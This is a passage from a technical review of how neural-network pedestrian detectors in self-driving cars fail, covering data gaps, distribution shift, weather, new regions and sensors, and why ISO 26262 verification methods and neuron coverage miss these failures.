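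The size of the gap in current detectors is also uncertain, and recent papers mostly repeat the older figures. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that the usual datasets have no age labels, so anyone measuring the gap has to add them first.

Posture is easier to study because software can derive it from marked joints. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, derived the postures of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities this way and tested eight detectors. The detectors did worse on people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. The side view matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The differences persisted among pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them.

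Scarcity doesn't fully explain them either, because three quarters of the pedestrians in this dataset have straight arms, and the detectors did worse on this majority. Some shapes may be harder to tell from a post or a tree trunk. Hidden legs were a bigger problem than hidden heads. For one detector, ALFNet, the miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden and about 7 points higher when an ear was hidden. When an ankle is hidden, a parked car is often hiding the whole lower body, so the ankle itself probably accounts for only part of the 31-point increase.

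Such comparisons are not easy to make for people in wheelchairs because there is too little suitable data. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a specialised dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken in indoor settings such as hospitals. A detector trained on these images would have many examples of wheelchairs, but none outdoors.

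### Shortcuts, unclear labels and limits of the model

Training lowers the loss using any pattern that helps predict the labels, even one unrelated to what makes something a pedestrian. If nearly everyone in the training images stands on a pavement or a zebra crossing, the network can learn to use kerbs and stripes as clues. It may then give a lower score to a person in the middle of an unmarked road. Willers and colleagues attribute this to the method itself, which extracts correlations rather than causes. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey.

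Ordinary tests rarely expose such a shortcut, because the test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images. Two networks that rely on different clues, and so have different insufficiencies, can even reach the same loss. Developers therefore cannot tell from the loss which insufficiencies their network has.

Unclear concepts cause problems earlier, when people label the data. Under Czarnecki and Salay's definition, the woman in Tempe was a pedestrian because she was pushing her bicycle, not riding it. A man in a wheelchair is harder to classify, because some labellers might count him as a rider. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how often labellers disagree. Li and colleagues measured agreement on age using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two labellers scored 0.83 to 0.93, but they only had to tell children from adults,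 and only for people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible.

Adding data sometimes makes a model worse, and disagreement between datasets may be one reason. *UniFlow* (2025) suggests that this could explain why 3D detectors trained on several merged lidar datasets often do worse than detectors trained on one. Merging did help the paper's own model, which estimates how each lidar point moves, a task that needs no object classes. On a dataset recorded from a lorry at motorway speeds, which was not part of its training data, the merged model beat earlier models built for that dataset by 30.1%.

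Some limits come from the model and the sensors. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) distinguishes "inherited" causes of insufficiencies, which come with the principles of today's neural networks, from "acquired" causes, which developers introduce through their choice of data, architecture and training. The paper accepts the inherited causes as given. Abrecht and colleagues add that a single type of sensor may never be enough in some cases, such as when a pedestrian is almost completely hidden.

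Limited computing power may also force a manufacturer to install a less accurate model than the one that did best in the laboratory. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) timed networks that assign a class to every lidar point. On a computer of the kind that fits in a vehicle, the fastest network processed 14.1 scans a second, while the sensor delivered 20. The most accurate network processed only 4.1 a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

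### Three ways in which the world can differ

Let x stand for the sensor data and y for the correct output. Supervised training treats the labelled examples as a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which one can split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Distribution shift means that p(x, y) in operation differs from p(x, y) in the training data. The usual classification depends on which factor changes.

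In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. After the first snowfall, for example, the camera delivers images unlike any in the training set, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". The shift would not degrade a perfect model, but a real model has fitted p(y | x) only where it had training examples, and its output for other inputs depends on how that fit happens to extrapolate.

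In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that a blurred upright shape is ten times as likely to appear where there is a pedestrian as where there is none. In training data from suburbs and motorways, 1% of the candidate positions hold a pedestrian, so by Bayes' rule the shape is a pedestrian with probability

0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

In a busy town centre, where 10% of the positions hold a pedestrian, the same calculation gives 53%. The detector still reports 9% because it applies the proportions of its training data. If its threshold is 50%, it discards a shape that has a 53% chance of being a pedestrian.

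In concept change, p(y | x) changes, so the same image has a different correct label. A yellow line on a German road normally marks a temporary lane at roadworks and overrides the white lines, while in the United States it separates traffic in opposite directions. A lane detector trained in Germany could find every yellow line in Arizona and still be wrong about the direction of traffic on the other side. Unlabelled recordings from Arizona would not reveal the mistake, because the images look normal.

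Moving a car to a new place usually causes all three kinds at once, which is one reason the experiments below seldom isolate one.

### Weather and disturbed sensors

Fog and snow are so rare in the usual driving datasets that Li and colleagues had to leave them out of their study. Researchers therefore mostly use software to add bad weather to clean recordings. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes one benchmark, KITTI-C, which has 27 kinds of corruption for cameras and lidar, each at five levels of severity. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) explains how such simulations work. For fog, the software alters the image and deletes lidar points according to their distance. For rain, it deletes points at random and shifts the others slightly, and for snow it also adds false points.

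Abou Haidar and colleagues trained their networks on clean lidar scans and tested them on scans with eight kinds of corruption. For each class, they measured intersection over union, which is the number of points that both the model and the labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The table gives the mean over all classes, in per cent, for two of the networks on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore.

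| Condition | MinkowskiNet | HARP-NeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| Fog | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Wet ground | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 65.6 |
| Motion blur | 73.4 | 34.9 |
| Missing laser beams | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Crosstalk (stray pulses) | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Incomplete echoes | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Different sensor | 51.0 | 39.6 |

On clean data, MinkowskiNet and HARP-NeXt score less than four points apart. Motion blur barely changes MinkowskiNet's score but halves HARP-NeXt's, while stray pulses have the opposite effect. Abou Haidar and colleagues attribute MinkowskiNet's robustness to blur to the way it groups points into small cubes, which makes slight displacements matter less. Both networks had the same training data, so these differences come from their architectures. The clean scores don't show them, and neither does a combined corruption score, on which the two networks are within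 6% of each other.

A second sensor helps less if the software depends mainly on the first. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested detectors that combine camera and lidar data and were trained only on clean data. All of them lost much more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the camera images were.

Bad weather mainly causes camera-based detectors to miss objects. *VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on clear daytime images on 2,000 images with increasingly strong simulated weather. Missed detections rose at every step, while false detections mostly declined and confusions between classes, such as a car reported as a lorry, stayed rare. The detector uses a limited set of queries, each of which searches the image for one object and returns either the object or "nothing there". In fog, the internal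 signal for an object spreads into the background and becomes too weak, so the query returns "nothing there". Bad weather therefore tends to produce missed detections, which leave later software nothing to check.

These results all depend on how realistic the simulated weather is, and real weather also changes how people behave. In rainy lidar recordings from Paris that Abou Haidar and colleagues used, pedestrians carry umbrellas that distort their outlines, and puddles hide parts of the road. Randomly deleting points from a dry scan does not reproduce these effects.

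### New countries and new sensors

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based 3D detector on KITTI, a dataset recorded in fine weather around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, the detector scored 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the same detector trained on Waymo's data.

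Most of the drop came from wrong box sizes rather than a failure to detect American cars. A car counts as found only if its predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union above 0.7. A perfectly placed box that is 12% too small in each dimension reaches only 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, so it counts as a miss. The best-selling vehicle was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf in Germany and a five-metre Ford pickup in the United States. When Wang and colleagues gave the detected cars their true sizes and changed nothing else, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

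This is partly a case of concept change. A lidar scans a car from one side only, so the network has to estimate the length from the cars it was trained on, and the same rear end belongs to a longer vehicle in Arizona than in Karlsruhe. It was also fairly easy to correct. Retraining on German scans with cars enlarged to the American average brought the score to 53.3, and retraining with just ten labelled American scenes brought it to 70.9. The remaining gap to 85.3 has other causes. Regions also differ in more than car size. *MDT3D* (2023) notes that in one dataset from dense Chinese cities, cars are generally closer to the sensor than in KITTI because the roads are narrower.

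A newer test is less encouraging. Abou Haidar and colleagues took networks trained on nuScenes and ran them, without any adaptation, on the recordings from Paris, which were made with the same model of lidar. MinkowskiNet did best, but its score still fell from 73.5% to 32.5%. In Paris it scored 83.5% for buildings and other man-made structures, 51.7% for pedestrians and only 0.4% for bicycles. The networks only label points, so box sizes don't affect these scores.

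Some networks failed on scans from Paris, which were recorded with a different lidar from the one used in training. FRNet had the highest score on SemanticKITTI, a German dataset recorded with a 64-beam lidar, but it fell from 66.0% to 3.4% on the 32-beam scans from Paris and found practically no people. MinkowskiNet scored 33.3% on the same scans. FRNet flattens each scan into an image before processing it, and the layout of that image depends on the number and angles of the beams. A manufacturer that changed its lidar supplier would therefore risk the same effect even if its vehicles were still used only in Germany.

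The Paris averages probably overstate the danger somewhat, because they weight every class equally, including trailers, for which every network trained on nuScenes scored zero. Labelling rules may also differ between datasets. But the pedestrian figures alone are poor enough to be a concern.

### New kinds of object

The environment can also change after the training data is collected, even if the car stays in the same area. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many detection datasets were made. A detector trained on such a dataset has no class for a scooter rider and would generally report a pedestrian. That is better than reporting nothing, but the wrong label affects how the rider's motion is predicted. A planner that uses walking speed would predict that the rider moves about 1.4 metres in the next second, but a rider travelling at 20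 km/h covers 5.6 metres.

Classifiers usually divide a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of classes. If an object is of a kind that didn't exist when the developers wrote the list, the whole 100% still goes to the listed classes. Willers and colleagues add that common networks can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from the training data, so an unfamiliar object doesn't necessarily get a low score.

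Other changes are slower, such as new fashions, new car models, and aging sensors. Each makes the training data slightly less representative every year, and does the same to a test set from the same period. A detector can therefore keep its original test score while its performance on the road declines.

### How far larger pretrained models have narrowed the gaps

Developers now usually adapt a large model already trained on a huge collection of images instead of training a camera network from scratch. *COCO-O* (2023) measured how well this protects against unfamiliar images by comparing detectors' scores on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, with their scores on a second set showing the same kinds of object in bad weather or as drawings and paintings. The score of EVA, a detector built on a very large pretrained network, fell only from 64.2 to 57.8, while that of YOLOR-D6, a fast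 detector, fell from about 57 to 33.

Another detector with a very large pretrained network dropped from 58.7 to about 34, so size alone did not bring the benefit. The robust detector, EVA, was also slow, processing 0.8 images a second compared with 34 for YOLOR-D6. At EVA's rate, a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres between images.

Later models needed less training to adapt. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a general vision model from Meta. Meta left the model unchanged and added a comparatively small detector on top, which together set a record on COCO, with a larger lead on the unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues used DINOv3 to make their own detector more robust, because DINOv3's internal signals for objects stayed clear in simulated fog, rain and darkness. Their detector's missed detections then increased much more slowly as the weather got worse. However, part of their method needs DINOv3's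 output for every new image, so the car would have to run the large model too.

There is less evidence about pretraining for lidar. Abou Haidar and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so the poor results in Paris are not evidence for or against pretraining. One task in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) was to move a lidar detector between cars, drones and four-legged robots. The winning team pretrained its model on several datasets, but it also converted all scans to a common viewpoint and stabilised the output during operation. Pretraining seems to have considerably narrowed the gaps caused by weather and image style. It is unclear whether it has done the same for children or wheelchair users, because a standard benchmark without labels for these groups cannot measure those gaps.

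### Causes that more data cannot remove

The usual response to an insufficiency is to collect more data. We can roughly judge whether this would work for each of the fourteen concerns from Abrecht and colleagues' descriptions and the experiments above, although they do not rate the concerns this way themselves.

| Safety concern | Would more data remove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail | No |
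| The data do not cover the whole ODD | Partly; rare conditions always remain |
| The world changes over time | Only until the next change |
| Training data leak into the test set | No; the sets need separating |
| Labels are poor | No; the labelling has to improve |
| The data are biased | Largely, if the new data show the missing groups |
| The data come from the wrong place or sensor | Largely, if the new data come from the right one |
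| Design choices in training have side effects | No |
| Confidence values are unreliable | Partly |
| Small changes in the input alter the output | Partly |
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches its output | No |
| Intention, specification and model diverge | Partly |
| Metrics ignore safety | No; the metrics have to change |
| Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Only for cases that someone finds |

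The choice of metric can cause insufficiencies regardless of the amount of data. FRNet came first on SemanticKITTI when Abou Haidar and colleagues averaged scores over all 19 classes. When they merged the classes into seven broader ones, FRNet scored 55.6% on people and riders, against 83.5% for MinkowskiNet. A team that chose its network by the average would have picked FRNet, which is much worse than MinkowskiNet at recognising people, and using the same average on a bigger dataset would not have revealed the problem.

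More training data can have side effects even when it helps. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding examples of a rare group may change a model's performance on other groups, and that training against adversarial images can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

Changes over time are the only cause that manufacturers cannot address before release, because they cannot collect training images of, for example, vehicles that do not exist yet. ISO 21448 therefore requires them to keep monitoring their systems in the field, both to check their original risk estimate and to find new risks as the surroundings change.

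## Why do software error-detection methods miss performance insufficiencies?

Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets out how carmakers check software, a practice that long predates neural networks in cars. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 methods in it, from naming conventions to tests of the finished system. The要 strength of each recommendation depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating from A to D that rises with the risk. Salay and Czarnecki describe the underlying principle as the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. It does not centre on measuring how often the software is wrong.

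*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the standard "fault-oriented". The standard's methods mostly work by comparing two things, such as code with a coding rule or a message with its checksum. Such a comparison can reveal a missed pedestrian only if at least one of the two things depends on whether a pedestrian was there, and in most of the methods neither does.

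### Code review and static analysis

In a code review, engineers compare the source code with its design and with coding rules. A careful reviewer has a good chance of noticing the minus sign that put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the map. Static analysis tools automate part of this work by examining the code without running it. They report, for example, variables that the program uses before giving them a value.

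Neither method helps with the weights. The vehicle's software loads them from a file of perhaps 20 million numbers, such as 0.0132 and −0.2071. No coding rule forbids these values, and no design document specifies what they should be. Salay and Czarnecki note that people could recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like. But they would first have to be able to read the logic. The University of York attributes this difficulty to the design of such systems, which determines how they learn but not what they will learn.

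Some analysis tools look for operations that can fail, such as a division by zero. They work out which values each variable can take and compare them with the values for which the operation is defined. Suppose a routine estimates a pedestrian's distance by dividing by the height of the box in the image. If the network can return a box with a height of zero, the division can fail, and a good tool warns of this before the car is driven. But when the network misses a pedestrian, no operation fails. A score of 0.03 for the man in the reclining wheelchair is as valid a number as 0.97, and the program can compare either with its threshold of 0.50.

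These tools can catch one sort of missed detection. In ordinary computer arithmetic, zero divided by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and the program keeps running. Any check of whether this value exceeds a threshold is false, so the program drops a pedestrian with this score from the list without reporting an error. The planning software receives the same output as it would from a performance insufficiency, but the cause is a coding fault.

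### Tests against requirements

A unit test compares the output for a chosen input with the output specified by a requirement. Three tests of the box routine, with a pedestrian two metres to the left, straight ahead and two metres to the right, would expose the minus sign. Engineers choose such inputs by dividing all possible inputs into equivalence classes, whose members the program should treat alike, and testing a few members of each. This is reasonable for ordinary code because all members of a class usually pass through the same lines for the same reason. A network, however, may treat members of a class differently. It may detect a man in a dark coat against a white wall but miss him against a dark hedge, although most people would put both images in one class.

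Testing differs from the other methods because a test's expected output depends on what was in front of the camera. One labelled image of the man in the wheelchair could therefore expose the gap. The test suite misses it because nobody included such an image, and the people who choose test images often overlook the same things as those who chose the training images.

A failed test also means something different for a trained model than for conventional software. Salay and Czarnecki note that Part 6 treats every failure on the test set as serious at every ASIL, because developers can eliminate all software errors on inputs they know about. Hardware, however, is allowed a very low rate of random failures. A detector that misses 5% of its test pedestrians cannot meet the software rule, so its developers need a tolerable error rate instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025)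 objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes such rates as given. They must first be derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, and the paper argues that existing standards do not provide for this derivation in cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

Experts also differ on whether unit testing applies. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who works for the safety assessment and certification company exida, lists it among seven traditional techniques that are "not directly applicable" to typical AI models. Salay and Czarnecki consider tests against requirements usable for whatever the requirements cover. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a "unit". Engineers can test a whole detector like any other component, but nobody can specify what a building block of the network, such as a single neuron, should do. ISO's August 2024 draft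 of ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units within neural networks, so its drafters evidently saw this ambiguity too.

Part 6 also lists fault injection, in which engineers damage a component on purpose and observe what happens. In a network, they can change weights at random. The test measures how well the detector works after those changes, but the wheelchair gap exists before any weights are changed.

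### Why one image can cover the code

No set of tests is complete, so Part 6 calls for developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. It lists three metrics:

- Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute.
- Branch coverage is the share of branches they execute, which means that each decision has to come out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.

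A low coverage figure indicates missing tests or code that is not needed to meet any requirement. The method works because programmers handle special cases in separate branches. If a detector had a branch for people in wheelchairs and no test included one, the coverage tool would list that branch as never executed.

The code that runs a simple feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its results only to the next, has no such branches. In outline, an invented detector of this type looks like this:

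```
for each layer:
    for each neuron j in the layer:
        total = bias[j]
        for each input i:
            total = total + weight[j][i] * input[i]
        if total > 0: output[j] = total
        else:         output[j] = 0

for each candidate box b:
    if score[b] > 0.5 and height[b] > 10:
        add b to the object list
```

Suppose the developers run the program on a single street scene with one pedestrian nearby and another far away. Every statement executes. The program reaches the decision "total > 0" once for each of 10,000 neurons, and some totals will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so both branches execute.

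The last decision has two conditions, and MC/DC requires three cases for it: one where both conditions are true, and one for each condition being false while the other is true. The nearby pedestrian supplies the first case. A large box around a piece of empty road supplies the second, with enough height but a low score. The distant pedestrian supplies the third, with a high score but a height of only eight pixels. This one image therefore brings all three metrics to 100% for this code. In a real program, the code left uncovered would mainly be the code that handles exceptional events, such as a missing image.

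After that, the developers could add a million images, with or without wheelchairs, and the tool would still report 100%. If they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but the code that calculates the layers would still reach full coverage with one image. Many programs replace the first decision with a function that returns the larger of the total and zero, which leaves no branch there to count.

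Counting combinations of branches would distinguish between images, but there are far too many of them. If each of 10,000 neurons can be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Researchers have proposed more practical substitutes, such as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that the tests activate.

The problem affects some trained models less than others. A decision tree is a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions, and Salay and Czarnecki note that branch coverage and MC/DC apply to it directly. Developers could tell from an unexecuted branch which kind of input they had not tested.

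### An empty list that passes every check

Part 6 also recommends mechanisms that detect errors while the car is driving. The network in Hawkins's use case returns four coordinates for each object it detects. Suppose a similar detector sends the planner its list of objects ten times a second. The man in the wheelchair is the only person in view, and the detector misses him, so the list is empty. The table shows how five common mechanisms would handle this list.

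| Mechanism | What it compares | A fault it catches | Result for the empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Each value with its permitted range | A box edge at pixel 70,000 in an image 1,920 pixels wide | Pass: zero objects is a permitted number |
| Checksum | The data received with a number calculated before sending | A bit that flips on the way to the planner | Pass: the list arrived as sent |
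| Watchdog | The time of arrival with a deadline | A detector that has stopped responding | Pass: the list arrived within 100 milliseconds |
| Control-flow monitoring | The order of the program's steps with the planned order | A jump that skips the detection stage | Pass: every stage ran in order |
| Duplicated execution | The outputs of two processors running the same program | A bit that flips in one of the processors | Pass: both lists are empty |

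The range check on the coordinates passes because a rule such as "for every box in the list, the left edge lies between 0 and 1,920" is true of an empty list, which has no box to violate it. The engineers cannot forbid empty lists, because an empty list is correct when the road is empty.

Duplicated execution fails to detect a performance insufficiency because both processors apply the same weights to the same image. If the model misses an object, two correctly working processors will always produce the same wrong output. Two differently trained models might produce different outputs, and Part 6 lists diverse software among its mechanisms. A checksum on the stored weights also fails, because it only checks that they match the weights the engineers approved, which already contain the insufficiency.

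Uber's system in Tempe likewise reported no failures before the crash.

Checks on the input are somewhat more useful. The preprocessing stage in Hawkins's detector can reject images that are too dark, too noisy, or show signs of camera damage such as dead pixels, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. This check catches triggering conditions that spoil the whole image, probably including low sun that blinds the camera, but it accepts a sharp, well-lit image of an unusual pedestrian.

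Another possibility is a plausibility check based on what people know about pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two sorts of rule. If D(x) means that the detector reports a pedestrian in image region x, the rules have the form

D(x) ⇒ N(x) and S(x) ⇒ D(x)

A detector's output can be checked against a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, such as being less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. If the detector reports a three-metre pedestrian, this check exposes a false detection. It cannot expose a missed pedestrian, because it applies only where the detector reports one.

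Catching the miss requires the second rule, which uses a condition S that is sufficient for something to be a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example is an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing upright. They point out that a person sitting in a wheelchair does not satisfy this condition, so the check would not catch the miss either. A deeper problem is that applying the rule requires a program that finds heads and legs in an array of pixels, and nobody can fully specify a head or a leg any more than they can specify a pedestrian.

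### How many of the methods carry over

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) assessed whether each method in Part 6 could apply to a trained component. It counted 75 methods, 34 of which concern individual software units. (The later count of 83 also includes eight coding guidelines, which probably explains the difference.) About 40% of the 34, or roughly 14 methods, did not apply, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a network. The rest applied either directly or after adaptation. Most of the highly recommended methods that applied directly belonged to the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

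The 2018 study examined why methods fail to carry over. Salay and Czarnecki identified two obstacles: perception has no complete specification, and people cannot interpret a neural network. They calculated the share of methods that survive each obstacle for a given ASIL a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

C(m) is 1 if method m remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. For example, if one highly recommended method remains usable and one recommended method does not, the score is 2/3. The table gives the average scores over the four levels.

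| Situation | Verification methods usable | Testing methods usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

Verification here covers reviews, static analysis and proofs. A typical pedestrian detector presents both obstacles at once, but the study did not score that case. A method that fails with one obstacle is unlikely to work with both, so the share of usable methods should be at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

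These figures are the researchers' own judgements about the 2011 edition, and they are percentages of methods, not of defects. A method can apply to a trained model without finding any insufficiencies, as fault injection does. The percentages therefore probably overstate how much Part 6 helps to find insufficiencies, except through tests on well-chosen images.

Annex C of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 is a similar gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. It covers Part 4, on system-level development, and Part 6, which takes up most of the annex's roughly seven pages. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Any such tailoring has limited reach because the draft adapts ISO 26262 only for malfunctions.

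The draft also does not replace the 83 methods with a new list. ISO explains that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project has to build its own argument that its system is safe. O'Brien sees this as an advantage because companies can develop their own techniques, but adds that the industry has not yet agreed on how to show that the risk is acceptably low. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries, covers similar obstacles, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage.

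Companies have been slow to adapt. The master's thesis *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) analysed twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company procedures for conforming to it were largely absent. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible for a specification that was then only 18 months old.

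### How a hazard rating can exclude a component

Before developers apply any of these methods, they rate the hazards of the function. Under ISO 26262, they assign classes for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), where C3 means that a driver can hardly control the situation. The standard's table of ASILs is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total is rated QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough and the safety methods do not apply.

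*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) shows how this can hide an insufficiency. It analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. Perception software determines whether the car is on such a road. In the paper's example, the car is on a similar-looking road next to a motorway, but the software places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

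The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which total 6 and so give a rating of QM. It classed the event as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 gave the same severity and controllability, but that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk because both classes are above zero, however rarely the situation occurs.

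The two rules give different results for many combinations of classes. Of the 36 in the ASIL table, 18 give QM, but all 36 have a severity and a controllability above zero, so ISO 21448 would call for an assessment of the remaining risk in every case. A team that takes QM to mean "harmless" would skip that assessment for those 18. Abbaspour and colleagues call this reading a common misunderstanding, though they do not measure how common it is. They also assume that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion.

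The controllability class may also be too low. C2 means "normally controllable", but drivers may not realise that anything is wrong if the car has just signalled that they can let go of the wheel. Raising the class to C3 would bring the total to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A. Even then, most of the methods this adds would still miss performance insufficiencies. The more serious consequence of a QM rating is that nobody carries out the ISO 21448 analysis, which could reveal that the software confuses the two roads.

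### What the conventional methods still catch

Conventional methods are as necessary for a system with a trained model as for other software, because ordinary code surrounds the model. Burton considers them suitable for the platforms that train and run the model, where they can find faults such as wrong pointers and divisions by zero. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, draws the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 component by component. A preprocessing stage that uses no AI falls under ISO 26262 even if it is part of an AI system. In Hawkins's detector, ISO 26262 would therefore cover conventional code for resizing images and evening out the light.

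Some faults that seem specific to neural networks are ordinary software faults. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki give the example of a neuron that randomly changes its connections during operation. The cause would be a fault in the software that runs the network, so the usual error-detection methods apply. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning, and their 2017 paper recommends that ISO 26262 require specialised tools to find them.

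Coding faults in the training software can create performance insufficiencies. Training programs often mirror images from left to right to add variety, and they have to mirror the labels as well. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a box marking a pedestrian from pixel 200 to pixel 260 has to move to between 1,660 and 1,720. If a programmer forgets this step, every mirrored image trains the network to report a pedestrian in the wrong place and to ignore the real one. Training will still run to the end, and the loss may still fall, because the original images have correct labels. The vehicle then has a weaker detector, even though its own code contains no fault. A unit test with a single box would have exposed the mistake before training, but nobody could find it afterwards by inspecting the weights.

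*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a general shift of focus under ISO/PAS 8800 from the implementation to data and tooling. The August 2024 draft accordingly has a clause on how far developers can rely on their AI frameworks and software tools.

Conventional checks also help engineers find out why a car missed a pedestrian. If the vehicle's software misses the pedestrian in a recorded image but the original training software does not, the cause is probably in the preprocessing or in the conversion of the network for the vehicle's chip. If both versions miss the pedestrian, the cause is in the weights or in code they share, and it is worth testing that code before paying for new training images.

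## Do testing and proof methods adapted to neural networks find insufficiencies?

Conventional testing and proof methods adapted to neural networks can find some insufficiencies, but rarely those caused by a kind of pedestrian missing from the data. Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. Metamorphic and differential testing look for wrong outputs without labelled images, and formal verification proves mathematical statements about a network's outputs. The results of these methods depend on the network's weights, unlike a code coverage figure.

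### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. They ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed every line of code in all 15, but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. In three networks that steer a car from camera images, the inputs activated only 2.5% to 3.9%.

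A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a network with the set of neurons N, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. The table gives invented outputs for a network of four neurons.

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
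| Adult crossing in daylight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Empty road at night | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Man in the reclining wheelchair | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first two images activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. The image of the man in the wheelchair activates only neurons 1 and 3, both already covered, so adding it leaves coverage at 75%. Adding the noise image raises coverage to 100%. A tester who selected images by this metric would therefore keep the noise image and discard the one of the man. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the coverage of the first two images alone to 100%.

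Pei and colleagues argued that coverage is meaningful because neurons tend to respond to different features. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. Low coverage can therefore indicate that a test set lacks whole classes of input. High coverage is less informative because it is easy to reach. Starting from 12 road images, DeepXplore took 10 to 12 seconds to generate tests that activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the steering networks. Those tests were altered copies of the same 12 scenes, so they can't contain many kinds of pedestrian.

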